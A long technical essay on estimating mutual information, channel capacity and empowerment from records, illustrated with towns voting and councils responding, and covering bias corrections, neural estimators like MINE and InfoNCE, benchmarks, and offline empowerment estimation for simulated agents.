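In *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, Bâ (2026) derives this from an older result about entropy. An entropy estimated from N records spread over m categories is too low by about (m − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. Mutual information is the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the outcomes, minus their joint entropy. The joint entropy has rc categories and is underestimated the most, so subtracting it makes the mutual information too high by an amount proportional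 to (rc − 1) − (r − 1) − (c − 1), which equals (r − 1)(c − 1).

For the vote and the council's decision, with two rows, two columns and 1,000 towns, the excess is a negligible 0.0007 bits. For 50 actions, 50 outcomes and 1,000 records, it is about 1.7 bits, more than the 1 bit that complete control over a yes/no decision would provide. The formula assumes a large sample, and this table has fewer records than cells, but a direct calculation with evenly spread actions and outcomes still gives about 1.6 bits. Fifty kinds of public pressure and fifty kinds of policy would be a coarse description of a country's politics, and few countries could supply 1,000 comparable decisions.

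The formula describes mutual information at the recorded mix of actions. The error is larger for capacity, because the algorithm gives extra weight to any row that looks distinctive, and a row with few records is most likely to look distinctive by chance. Suppose councils ignore the vote and adopt the measure 86.5% of the time, and 950 towns vote yes while 50 vote no. The maximisation moves towards an even mix of yes and no votes, so the no row counts for half of the result although it is based on only 50 towns. The average spurious capacity is then about 0.004 bits, five times the spurious mutual information.

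Bâ corrects for this by subtracting the expected excess. In simulations with unrelated variables, the corrected estimates centre near zero, and subtracting a constant adds no random error. But the correction works only while the formula for the excess is reasonably accurate. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) examines the case where an analyst sorts data into so many categories that nearly every one contains a single sample. The estimated information between category and label then approaches the full entropy of the labels, whether or not the two are related, and the standard corrections don't fix this error.

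This could easily happen with towns. If an analyst describes each town's campaign in so much detail that no two match, each of the 1,000 rows contains one town, and the campaign appears to predict the decision perfectly. The estimated mutual information is then 0.571 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the decision, and the estimated capacity is a full bit, even if every council made its decision by drawing lots. Applying the standard correction to the mutual information gives −0.15 bits, but mutual information cannot be negative.

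### Long sequences and rare actions

The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. Ten yes/no votes allow 1,024 sequences, more than the 1,000 towns, and twenty votes allow more than a million. Computation also becomes a problem. Jung and colleagues use a version of Blahut–Arimoto for continuous outcomes, and the work it requires per pass grows with the square of the number of sequences.

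Jung and colleagues learn a one-step transition model from samples and apply it repeatedly, which avoids tabulating whole sequences. Suppose an action keeps the agent where it is with probability 0.9, and repeating the action cannot bring it back once it has left. The model then gives a probability of 0.81 that the agent stays there when it takes the action twice, even if no one has observed that two-step sequence. This method needs far fewer records, but it works only if the recorded state includes everything that affects the next step. In a simulated machine, the positions and speeds of the parts may be enough. For a council, the analyst would need its finances, its alliances and its memory of previous votes. Jung and colleagues also carry forward only the average prediction at each step, which understates the uncertainty. They consider the error negligible over the three to five steps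 they use, but over longer sequences it would tend to make outcomes look more distinguishable than they are.

Rare actions are easier to deal with in a laboratory. *Maximal-Capacity Discrete Memoryless Channel Identification* (2024) recommends testing every action equally often before searching for the best mix of actions. If an experimenter could set the votes of 500 towns to yes and 500 to no, the standard error of the adoption rate after a no would be 1.8 percentage points, compared with 5.7 points when only 50 towns vote no. A researcher working from records cannot choose how often each action occurs. Even when every action is sampled equally often, it is unclear how to put a tight confidence interval around a capacity without further assumptions, partly because two equally good mixes may have no action in common.

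### Continuous actions and outcomes

Capacity can be infinite when actions and outcomes are continuous. If towns could request any level of spending, and councils then spent exactly that sum, every figure would produce a distinct result and the capacity would have no limit. Noise alone doesn't solve this. If councils missed the requested figure by a random amount, towns could still choose figures so far apart that the errors hardly mattered. A finite capacity requires both noise and some limit on how extreme the actions can be. For bell-shaped noise with variance σ², and actions whose variance can be at most P, the formula is

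C = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²).

Both quantities may depend on the analyst's choices. Jung and colleagues add a little artificial noise to their simulated machines, because otherwise every action would lead to a distinct state and empowerment would be at its maximum everywhere. When the noise is small, halving its standard deviation adds almost one bit of empowerment. An estimate of a society's empowerment over something like public spending would therefore depend partly on the smallest difference in spending the analyst chose to count.

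### Actual and potential influence

Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, estimate capacity from continuous data without first building a table. They distinguish factual influence from potential influence, which correspond to effective and potential empowerment. Their example is a city with very few smokers, where smoking always leads to lung cancer. If 1% of residents smoke and nobody else gets the disease, the factual influence of smoking is 0.08 bits and its potential influence is one bit.

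Gao and colleagues propose five axioms for a measure of potential influence:

- It is zero exactly when every action leads to the same distribution of outcomes.
- Two channels in a chain have no more influence than either one alone.
- The influences of two channels that operate separately add up.
- It depends only on the range of outcome distributions that people could produce by mixing their actions, and it never falls when that range expands.
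- It reaches its maximum exactly when every outcome has some action that is certain to produce it.

Capacity satisfies all five. The fourth is the most interesting for voting. If towns gain the option to abstain, and councils adopt the measure in 55% of the towns that abstain, the capacity stays at 0.398 bits, because towns could already produce a 55% chance by tossing a coin between yes and no. A simpler metric, which gives every action an equal share instead of searching for the best mix, would fall from 0.397 bits to 0.265 just because the ballot had an extra option.

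However, Gao and colleagues show that a family of related measures, the Rényi capacities, also satisfies the axioms. The axioms are a good argument against using equal shares, but a weaker one for measuring influence with capacity rather than another member of that family.

### Reweighting the records

The estimators of Gao and colleagues build on a method that compares each record with its nearest neighbours. For one record out of 1,000, the method finds the distance to, say, the fifth-closest record in action and outcome together. It then counts the records within that distance in action alone and in outcome alone. Suppose there are 50 of each. If action and outcome were unrelated, about 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 records would be close in both. The actual number is five, twice as many, so this record contributes about one bit. The average over all records, with small corrections, estimates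 the mutual information.

To estimate influence under a different mix of actions, Gao and colleagues weight each record by its action's desired frequency divided by its recorded frequency. If the desired mix were half yes and half no, each yes-voting town would get a weight of 0.53 and each no-voting town a weight of 10, so one misrecorded no-voting town would count as much as 19 misrecorded yes-voting towns. The method also applies these weights when counting neighbours in outcome, because a different mix of actions would change how common each outcome is.

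Their second estimator estimates the capacity by searching for the weights that give the highest result. For continuous actions, it also limits the actions' average squared size to the value found in the sample, which keeps the capacity finite. But this limit reintroduces some dependence on present behaviour. If people start acting more timidly, the limit tightens and the estimated capacity falls, even though bold actions would have the same effects as before.

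Gao and colleagues prove that the capacity estimate converges to the true value, but their proof covers only discrete actions and holds only up to the resolution of a grid of allowed weights. It requires the ratio between an action's share in the best mix and its share in the records to stay between two positive constants. For the councils, the best mix contains 48.2% no votes and the records contain 5%, so the ratio is 9.6. If no town ever votes no, the ratio is infinite and the proof doesn't apply, which is the overlap problem again. Because the lower constant is positive, the proof also excludes actions that the best mix leaves out, such as the abstention above. The proof gives no rate of convergence, so an analyst can't use it to work out how far off an estimate from 1,000 records might be.

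### Tests with known or expected answers

Gao and colleagues tried both estimators on measurements of gene activity in individual immune cells (T-cells). Krishnaswamy and colleagues had published the data in 2014 along with their own estimator, DREMI, which is close to the equal-shares measure. In each pathway studied, one gene influences a second, which influences a third. After a drug activates the pathway, the first link should strengthen early and the second later. Krishnaswamy and colleagues had reported that DREMI detects this pattern, while ordinary correlation and mutual information do not.

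With all the cells, both new estimators also found the expected pattern. Gao and colleagues then repeatedly drew smaller samples, 100 at each size, and counted how often each method still succeeded. The capacity estimator did best, followed by the equal-shares estimator and then DREMI. The ranking was the same in ordinary T-cells and in T-cells exposed to an antigen. This is good evidence that reweighting makes better use of scarce data, but weaker evidence that the estimates in bits are accurate, because success depended only on when each link peaked. An estimator that doubled every value would also have passed.

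Gao and colleagues used simulations to check the accuracy of their capacity estimates. They generated an action between 0 and 1, added Gaussian noise at three levels, and compared the estimates with the exact formula. The true capacities were only about 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02 bits, and capacities this small may be realistic for many forms of political influence. Gao and colleagues' estimator needed many fewer samples than Blahut–Arimoto run on a table of rounded values. However, the simulations had only one action variable, and they expect the search for weights to be much harder when actions have many dimensions.

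They also tested whether the measures could tell cause from effect in a standard collection of paired variables. The capacity estimator chose the right direction 53% of the time and the equal-shares estimator 45%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other methods had reached 60–70% on the same collection, which Gao and colleagues note contains substantial confounding. The failure is unsurprising because an analyst can compute a capacity in either direction. For example, the table of 1,000 towns gives 0.398 bits from the vote to the council's decision and 0.14 bits from the decision to the vote, but neither figure is evidence that one influences the other.

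### Allowing for circumstances

Rahimzamani and Kannan (2017), in *Potential Conditional Mutual Information*, extend the method to cases where a third factor influences both action and outcome. In their example, the outcome is the sum of the action and the third factor, which are nearly equal in the data. The action barely varies once the third factor is fixed, so the ordinary conditional mutual information between action and outcome is close to zero, even though changing the action would change the outcome. To correct for this, they calculate the information as though the action and the third factor had a different joint distribution, such as one where they are independent and uniformly distributed.

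This repairs the definition but can't supply missing data. The estimator needs every combination of action and circumstance to appear in the records at a frequency not too far from the chosen one, so it can't help with the earlier example in which every town voted as its large employer wished.

The method is better suited to records with long uneventful periods. Rahimzamani and Kannan noticed that they became worse at inferring which genes influence others as they collected more data, because the cells were settling into a steady state and the later measurements hardly varied. In a simulation, they added as many as 20,000 identical records to 1,000 informative ones. The ordinary measure fell towards zero, while theirs stayed about the same. A long series of uneventful elections could dilute political records in the same way.

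All their tests use equal shares. They also define a version, by analogy with capacity, that maximises over actions and circumstances together, but it would be a poor measure for a society. The conditional information is an average over circumstances, so the maximum puts all the weight on the circumstance that gives people the most influence. If half the councils obey the vote and half toss a coin, this version gives one bit, although the average capacity is half a bit.

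### Measuring yeast cells in bits

Cell biologists publish capacities in bits for real systems. In *Individual yeast cells signal at different levels but each with good precision*, Andrews and Brent (2025) studied how much a yeast cell's response reveals about the concentration of mating pheromone around it. The action was one of five pheromone doses, each given to about 100 cells. The outcome was the brightness, at 14 time points, of a fluorescent protein the cells were engineered to make in response.

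For a cell picked at random, the capacity was 1.35 bits, enough to distinguish two or three doses. But the cells differed in stable ways, so a cell that was bright early on usually stayed bright. These stable differences accounted for 91% of the variation in response, measurement error for 8%, and random noise inside the cells for about 1%. When only the internal noise was counted, an average cell had a capacity of 3.14 bits and could distinguish almost nine doses. Pooling different channels understates their average capacity, and here the pooled estimate was less than half the average for individual cells.

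No table with five rows can have a capacity above log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, so the figure of 3.14 depends on a curve that Andrews and Brent fitted between the doses. The curve was a Hill function, a standard formula for responses to chemicals, and it closely matched separate measurements. Nobody has a comparably reliable formula for how a government responds to strikes of different sizes. Because each cell received only one dose, Andrews and Brent also had to assume that its response followed the shape of the population average. *High capacity in G protein-coupled receptor signaling* avoids this assumption by giving several doses to each of 433 cells, and also finds a capacity well above earlier estimates. In *The MAPK/ERK channel capacity exceeds 6 bit/hour*, Nałęcz-Jawecki, Gagliardi and colleagues (2023) stimulated cells with random sequences of light pulses and found that a signalling pathway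 could carry at least 6 bits per hour.

### What social records lack

In the yeast and light-pulse experiments, the direction of influence is certain, because a cell's brightness can't change the dose a researcher has already given it. Voters and governments, by contrast, influence each other continually. A government may adopt a policy because the public wants it, or the public may come to want it because the government has promoted it, and both cases could produce the same data on opinions and policies.

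The researchers also set the dose themselves, which rules out confounders. The T-cell study is less secure because its action is the natural activity of a gene, and Gao and colleagues assume that no confounder exists. The yeast data show how such an assumption can fail even in a single cell. Some cells make more of every protein, partly because they have already copied their DNA, so two proteins can rise and fall together without either affecting the other. Andrews and Brent corrected for this by measuring a second protein that doesn't respond to pheromone, which raised the capacity for a random cell from 1.35 to 2.01 bits. A social analyst would need an equivalent for towns, such as a decision that reflects a council's general inclinations but that the vote cannot affect.

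Finally, laboratories have many comparable units and can repeat their trials. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues ran a second test of the remailer with 10,000 trials over three weeks, and also recorded the size and number of data packets. They shuffled the order of the trials so that changing network conditions would affect every input alike. Even then, they could say only that the capacity was probably between 0 and 0.041 bits. The yeast cells were genetically identical and acted independently, yet differences between them still hid most of each cell's capacity. There are only about 200 countries, they differ far more than yeast cells, and they copy one another's policies. An analyst could follow one country over time instead, but elections would keep replacing the government whose responses the analyst was trying to measure.

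## Variational and contrastive estimators tested against known answers

Counting outcomes doesn't work when no two are the same, as when a thousand councils each publish a different budget. A neural network can learn that two budgets are similar and apply what it learned from one to the other. Variational estimators train a network on a guessing task, such as guessing which campaign a council's budget followed, and convert its success into bits. Researchers have tested these estimators on artificial data with known answers.

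### Guessing the vote from the decision

Because mutual information is symmetric, it also equals an observer's uncertainty about the vote before learning the council's decision, H(A), minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, H(A|S). Calculating the remaining uncertainty requires p(a|s), the true probability of each action given each outcome. An analyst who doesn't know p(a|s) can train a model, known as a decoder, to look at the outcome and give each action a probability q(a|s). On average, the decoder's log score falls short of the score that the true probabilities would earn by

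Σ p(a,s) log₂ p(a|s) − Σ p(a,s) log₂ q(a|s) = Σ p(s) D(s),

where D(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's probabilities after outcome s. This divergence is never negative, so no decoder can beat the true probabilities on average, and

I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + Σ p(a,s) log₂ q(a|s).

David Barber and Felix Agakov published this bound in 2003. It is exact when the decoder is perfect.

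A bad decoder can make the bound too low to be useful, but never too high. Suppose the towns split evenly, so H(A) is one bit, and councils respond at the usual rates of 0.9 and 0.2. A simple decoder assigns 80% probability to a yes vote if the council adopted the measure and 80% to a no vote if it didn't. It favours the right vote in 85% of towns, and its average log score is −0.622, so the bound is 0.378 bits, just under the true 0.397. If the decoder assigns 99% to the same guesses, it is right equally often but is penalized more heavily for its mistakes, and the bound drops to −0.009 bits.

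That guarantee holds for exact averages. In practice, the analyst must score the decoder on towns it didn't train on, since a large network could memorise which budget went with which campaign. The analyst also needs H(A). An experimenter who assigns the actions knows it exactly, but an analyst working from records must estimate it, and an overestimate can push the bound above the true value.

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) uses the bound to estimate empowerment without a model of the world. The transition model enters the bound only through an average, which an agent can estimate by acting and observing the outcomes. The algorithm alternates between training the decoder on recent actions and outcomes and shifting the mix towards action sequences that the decoder can recognise from their results. With a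 perfect decoder, an action's average log score is log₂ p(a) + d(a), where d(a) is the quantity from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. If each action then gets a share proportional to 2 to the power of this score, the update matches Blahut–Arimoto except for a temperature setting that Mohamed and Rezende add to keep the optimisation from diverging.

The estimates correlated strongly with the true values (r² = 0.90) in cases where empowerment could also be computed exactly. But the agent had to try out each new mix of actions to collect data for the next round, which researchers can't ask an electorate to do.

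### Telling real pairs from mismatched ones

An analyst can also train a network to tell real action–outcome pairs from mismatched ones. The analyst makes the mismatched pairs by shuffling the records, so that each town's campaign is paired with another town's budget. If campaigns and budgets are unrelated, no network can tell the two sets apart. The more information campaigns and budgets share, the easier the task becomes.

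Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real pairs and the shuffled ones. The Donsker–Varadhan bound on it is

I(A; S) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − log₂ (average of 2^T over shuffled pairs),

where T can be any bounded score for a pair. The bound is exact when T is log₂ [ p(a,s) / p(a)p(s) ], which measures how much more common the pair is in the real records than after shuffling. For the evenly split towns, let T be 1 when vote and decision agree and −1 when they don't. Real pairs agree 85% of the time, so the first average is 0.7. Shuffled pairs agree half the time, so the second average is 1.25 and its logarithm is 0.322. The bound is again 0.378 bits. MINE, a widely used estimator from 2018, trains a neural network to find a good T.

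The second average is less reliable because each score is exponentiated, which lets a few shuffled pairs with very high scores dominate it. If the sample contains none of those pairs, the average is too low and the estimated "lower bound" can exceed the true information.

*InfoNCE*, a popular contrastive estimator, is more stable. The network sees one council's budget and K campaigns, of which one really preceded that budget and the others come from other towns. It gives each campaign a positive score f(a, s), and the probability it assigns to a campaign is that campaign's score divided by the sum of all K scores. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the real campaign. The estimate is the average of

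log₂ [ f(a₁, s) / ( (1/K) Σ f(aⱼ, s) ) ] = log₂ K + log₂ (probability assigned to the real campaign a₁).

A probability is at most one, so its logarithm is at most zero and the estimate can't exceed log₂ K. With 1,024 candidates, the limit is 10 bits, even if the mutual information between campaigns and budgets is 50 bits.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the estimate also falls short when the true value is below this limit. If the true information is 2 bits, InfoNCE gives at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 with 64. By the paper's formula, 10 true bits would come out as at most 9 with 1,024 candidates. Adding candidates reduces the shortfall, but the number of pairs to score grows with the square of the batch size. The shortfall is small for a yes/no decision. With 64 candidates, the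 formula lowers the towns' 0.397 bits by only 0.007.

Ordinary InfoNCE learns only relative scores, since multiplying every score for one budget by 100 would leave the probabilities unchanged. Ryu and colleagues fix the scale by adding an extra answer, the "anchor", for cases where none of the candidates is real. Each score then estimates how much more common a pair is in the real records than under random pairing, and averaging the logarithm of the scores over real pairs estimates the mutual information. This method was the most accurate in their tests, but its estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

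### Learning a Gaussian channel

The pair-matching estimates apply to whatever mix of actions the records contain. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, instead learn a simplified channel and calculate its capacity directly. One network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers (a "latent" representation), and another does the same for each sequence of actions. A third network takes the current state and produces a matrix G, which multiplies the compressed actions to predict the compressed outcome. Training penalises errors in this prediction and in reconstructing the original observations and actions. The reconstruction penalty helps limit the information lost in compression.

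Adding bell-shaped noise turns this into a Gaussian channel. A standard matrix decomposition then splits G into separate sub-channels with strengths gᵢ. If the noise has a variance of one and the total power of the actions is P, the capacity is

C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ² pᵢ), where the powers pᵢ sum to P.

The solution is known as *water-filling*. For example, residents might press their council about roads and schools, with 1/g² equal to 1 for roads and 2 for schools, and a total power of 3. The power is divided like three units of water poured into a tank whose floor is at height 1 on the roads side and height 2 on the schools side. The water settles at height 3, with two units over roads and one over schools. The capacity is ½ log₂ 3 + ½ log₂ 1.5, or 1.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if residents put all their power into roads. If they had only one unit of power, they should put all of it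 into roads.

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum, which has the most empowerment when it stands upright. From images alone, the method produced a map of empowerment close to the analytical solution, while Mohamed and Rezende's method failed to give the upright position a high value. Because the outputs were on different scales, Zhao and colleagues rescaled the maps before comparing methods. The test therefore supports the ranking of states but not the estimates of empowerment in bits.

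The number of bits depends partly on assumptions. An earlier version of the method, in Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel's *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019), assumes that the noise in the compressed space has a variance of one. *C-STEP* (2026) shows why this is often harmless for robots. When a system is deterministic and the noise is artificial, changing the amount of noise shifts every state's capacity by the same amount, so it doesn't change which state is best. But someone measuring a society would want the number itself. Even comparing two decades would require the same noise, power limit and compression in both, and retraining the networks on the later records could change all three.

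Water-filling also relies on a linear approximation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats the agent's actions as small disturbances and keeps only the linear part of the response. For the strike that needs 800 workers, this approximation gives zero influence when only ten have joined. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) also searches over the average action around which it linearizes, so in principle it could find the threshold, but it would still need information about what happens near 800 strikers.

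### How much a finite sample can prove

Better networks can't remove every limit on these estimators. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) consider any method that gives a lower bound on mutual information with 99% confidence for any data distribution. They prove that, with N records, the bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits.

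Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the actions, so a method that certifies 50 bits of mutual information also certifies that the actions have at least 50 bits of entropy. Suppose each of N towns runs a different campaign. The records fit a world with unlimited possible campaigns, but they also fit a world with only about 150 N², because N random draws from that many campaigns would almost never include a repeat. In the smaller world the entropy is at most log₂(150 N²), so a method guaranteed to be right in every world can't report more than that, which is the limit in the theorem.

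For 1,000 towns the limit is about 27 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion records. McAllester and Stratos derive a tighter limit of log₂ N, or about 10 bits for 1,000 pairs, for methods such as MINE that estimate the divergence between real and shuffled pairs from a sample of the shuffled ones. A pair that turns up only once in a thousand shuffles could have an enormous score, and a sample of 1,000 misses it more than a third of the time. They also point out an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

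Assumptions can get around these limits. If an analyst assumes that 100 votes are independent and that each affects only its own decision, the problem becomes 100 separate channels of at most one bit each, and a modest number of records is enough to estimate them. The estimate then depends heavily on these assumptions, which the records may not be able to confirm.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, find a related problem with MINE and similar methods. Even if the network has learned exactly how much more common each pair is in the real records, the average of this ratio over n shuffled pairs has a variance of at least

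(2^I − 1) / n,

where I is the true information in bits. The average should be exactly one. When I is large, nearly all shuffled pairs have a ratio close to zero, and a rare few have ratios large enough to bring the average back up to one. At 0.4 bits the minimum variance is negligible. At 10 bits, bringing the standard deviation down to 0.1 takes at least 100,000 pairs, and at 20 bits it takes at least 100 million. Capping the extreme ratios reduces the variance, as Song and Ermon show, but can introduce bias.

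They also propose three checks that don't require knowing the true answer, which makes them useful for social records:

- If two variables are independent, the estimate should be zero. An analyst can shuffle the votes among towns and see whether the estimated influence disappears.
- Processing the data should never increase the estimate. Adding a summary of a budget to the budget itself should change nothing.
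- Two independent copies should give twice the information. Treating pairs of unrelated towns as single units should double the estimate.

None of the estimators that Song and Ermon tried on images passed all three tests. MINE and InfoNCE failed the doubling test when there was a lot of information, because their estimates for two images were roughly the same as for one. Estimates from methods that model the full distribution of the data doubled almost perfectly, but these methods did badly when there was little information to find. Passing all three tests wouldn't prove that an estimate is accurate, and an estimator could pass them even on badly confounded records.

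### A benchmark from 2026

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. They start with pairs of variables whose mutual information they can calculate, then apply reversible transformations that make the data more complicated without changing the mutual information. They also run a more realistic test with photographs and handwritten digits. Two different images of the same digit, for instance, share only the identity of the digit, which is 3.3 bits when all ten digits are equally common.

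One of the tests shows how much the best method depends on the number of records. It uses two normally distributed variables with four dimensions each, and their true mutual information is 11.5 bits. Among the methods tested, KSG uses nearest neighbours, and MINDE-C uses a diffusion model, a network that learns a distribution by learning to remove noise.

| Estimator | 100 records | 1,000 records | 100,000 records |
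|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 4.8 bits | 7.4 bits | 10.6 bits |
| MINE | 9.0 bits | 9.7 bits | 9.6 bits |
| InfoNCE | 7.3 bits | 8.4 bits | 8.6 bits |
| MINDE-C | 520 bits | 41.7 bits | 11.3 bits |

MINDE-C is the most accurate of the four methods with 100,000 records but very inaccurate with 100. With 1,000 records, about as many as there are towns, its estimate of the information is more than three times the true value, while the other methods underestimate it. The overestimate is the more serious error for an analyst looking for evidence of human influence.

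In another test, Foresti and colleagues raised the true value to 185 bits, using 64 numbers on each side and 100,000 records. MINDE-C estimated 144 bits and MINE 13.7. InfoNCE stayed at 9.0 bits, its limit with 512 candidates. When each side was a single number and the true value was 2.9 bits, KSG, a nearest-neighbour method that needs little compute, was almost exactly right and InfoNCE gave 2.6. Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods do best on small, simple data, and diffusion models do best when there are many dimensions, a lot of information and plenty of records.

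Compressing the data first helped a great deal. MINE and InfoNCE are supposed to find the relevant features by themselves, but the variational methods failed completely on raw photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. After a separate network had reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, their errors were at most about 0.04 bits. KSG, which was too slow to run on raw images, did even better. (WKL, another nearest-neighbour method, which had come close to the truth on the bell-shaped data, found no information at all in the compressed photographs.)

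A council's budget could be compressed in the same way, but the photographs were an easier case. Foresti and colleagues knew that the images in each pair shared only their class, so a summary that preserved the class lost nothing the images shared. With a budget, nobody knows in advance which parts respond to voters. A summary that keeps total spending but drops the wording of a housing clause would miss any influence voters have over that clause, making the estimate too low.

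The benchmark also provides little evidence about weak influence. The smallest nonzero true value in the photograph tests was 0.72 bits. An experiment that raises adoption from 50% to 60% demonstrates only 0.007 bits, so even the small errors on compressed photographs would obscure it. For a single yes/no decision, a two-by-two table is simpler and probably safer than any of these networks.

### From an accurate estimate to empowerment

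Suppose an estimator were perfect. For the thousand towns of which 95% voted yes, it would report 0.089 bits, and it would report the same figure for every explanation of the records:

| How councils behave | Mutual information in the records | Capacity at the observed rates | Voters' true capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| They follow the vote | 0.089 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| They follow the large employer and ignore the vote | 0.089 | 0.398 | 0 |
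| They respond to the vote as strongly as the records allow | 0.089 | 0.398 | 0.73 |

Better neural networks and more training records bring the estimate closer to the true mutual information, 0.089. The benchmarks measure only how far the estimate is from that value.

Mutual information differs from capacity because of how people happen to act. Closing the gap means reweighting the actions, which requires overlap and an accurate model of how councils respond to rare votes. A network can perform well on the records without modeling those responses accurately. Suppose it predicts that councils adopt the measure 40% of the time when a town votes no, but the true rate is 20%. Because only 5% of towns vote no, the error worsens the network's average score by just 0.007 bits. The capacity calculated from its predictions, however, would be 0.215 bits instead of 0.398.

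The gap between association and causal effect is the most serious because association can overstate or understate the effect. When the observed rates are also the causal ones, the variational bound is at most the mutual information, which is at most the capacity, or empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* relies on this ordering when it treats the information under an agent's current policy as a lower bound on empowerment. That is reasonable for an agent that chooses its actions using only the recorded state, since the calculation holds that state fixed and nothing else can influence both the action and the result.

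When the data are confounded, a lower bound on mutual information may not be a lower bound on empowerment. Mutual information in the records is at most the capacity of the channel p(s|a), but empowerment is the capacity of p(s|do(a)), which can differ. In the towns with a large employer, a decoder can predict the vote from the council's decision better than chance because both follow the employer's wishes. A lower bound of 0.089 bits on the observed information is valid there, even though the voters' empowerment is zero.

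Giving the decoder more context can make the estimate worse. Suppose the analyst adds the employer's stance to the decoder's inputs but still starts from H(A), the entropy of the vote. The stance reveals the vote in every town, so the decoder predicts it perfectly and the estimate is 0.286 bits, the full entropy of the vote. This is the information that the decision and the stance together carry about the vote, and all of it comes from the stance. The calculation should start from the entropy of the vote given the stance, which is zero here, so the estimate would also be zero. But that wouldn't show that voters lack influence, because towns with the same kind of employer all voted the same way, so the data can't show whether a different vote would have changed the decision.

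Random assignment would remove the confounding and make the bound valid for empowerment. Suppose residents send one of two messages to each of several thousand councils, an experimenter chooses which by coin toss, and the full text of every reply is recorded. H(A) is then exactly one bit. If a decoder assigns 60% probability to its preferred guess and is right on 60% of replies it hasn't seen, residents have at least 0.029 bits of influence over what councils write, averaged across those councils. If that success rate was measured on 1,000 replies, the true rate could easily be 57%, which would reduce the bound to about 0.01 bits.

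## Empowerment estimated from recorded behaviour of simulated agents and assisted people

Decoders and pair-matching estimators measure the information in behaviour that has already occurred. Potential empowerment also covers behaviour that nobody has tried, such as a town passing a whole series of reforms. In October 2026 Garg and colleagues published a method for estimating potential empowerment from a fixed set of records, without a model of the world or new trials. Their records come from simulated robots, and the method doesn't require information about the robots' goals. Three related projects estimate effective empowerment, or a bound on it, for language-model agents and for people working with an AI assistant.

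### Skills and distant futures

In the original definition of empowerment, an agent chooses among sequences of actions. Garg and colleagues let it choose among *skills*. A skill gives the probability of each action in every state, so an agent following it can react to what happens. For a town, one skill might be to vote yes on everything, and another to vote no until the council changes. The method uses 50 equally likely skills and defines empowerment as the most information that the choice of skill could carry about a later state, maximised over what the skills do. According to *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), researchers commonly fix how often the agent uses each skill and optimise the skills' behaviour instead.

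Using each skill equally often lowers the estimate little here, because several skills can do the same thing. In the earlier example of 100 actions, 99 of them equivalent, 25 of the 50 skills could take the one distinct action and the other 25 could take any of the equivalent ones, which gives the full one bit. With 50 skills, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

The method draws the later state at random from the future. The chance of looking k steps ahead is (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Garg and colleagues set it to 0.99, so they look 99 steps ahead on average. A skill's *discounted state occupancy*, pᶻ(s⁺|s), is the probability that such a random look ahead finds the agent in state s⁺, if it starts in state s and follows skill z. The information is then the average of

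log₂ [ pᶻ(s⁺|s) / p(s⁺|s) ]

over skills and later states, where p(s⁺|s) is the occupancy averaged over all the skills.

### Predicting the results of a plan nobody followed

The records contain no examples of an agent following these skills, because the algorithm invents them during training. *Temporal-difference learning* predicts their results anyway, by building long-range predictions out of single recorded steps. It relies on the identity

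pᶻ(s⁺|s) = (1 − γ) × [1 if s is s⁺, otherwise 0] + γ × (average of pᶻ(s⁺|s′)),

where s′ is the state that follows when the agent takes the skill's action in s. The records supply the step from s to s′, and the current estimate supplies everything after that.

Suppose some towns voted to buy their private bus company, and their records stop soon after the purchase. Voters in other towns, which had always owned their buses, approved free fares. No town did both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every vote succeed, let free fares last for ever, and let γ be 0.5. For the skill "always vote yes", the algorithm can start with estimates of zero and apply the identity repeatedly to predict the chance of finding free fares:

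| Passes completed | Starting with free fares | Starting with public buses | Starting with a private company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

On the third pass, the prediction for towns with a private company begins to reflect what the algorithm learned from towns that already owned their buses. The limit of 0.25 is correct because free fares arrive after two steps and the chance of looking at least two steps ahead is a quarter. Joining recorded fragments like this is called *stitching*, and it lets the method predict a sequence of events that no town has gone through.

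If the only other skill is "always vote no", which leaves the private company in place, the choice between the two skills carries 0.31 bits. The figure is low because half of the look-aheads are zero steps long, so they end before anything has changed. With γ at 0.99, it would be 0.96 bits.

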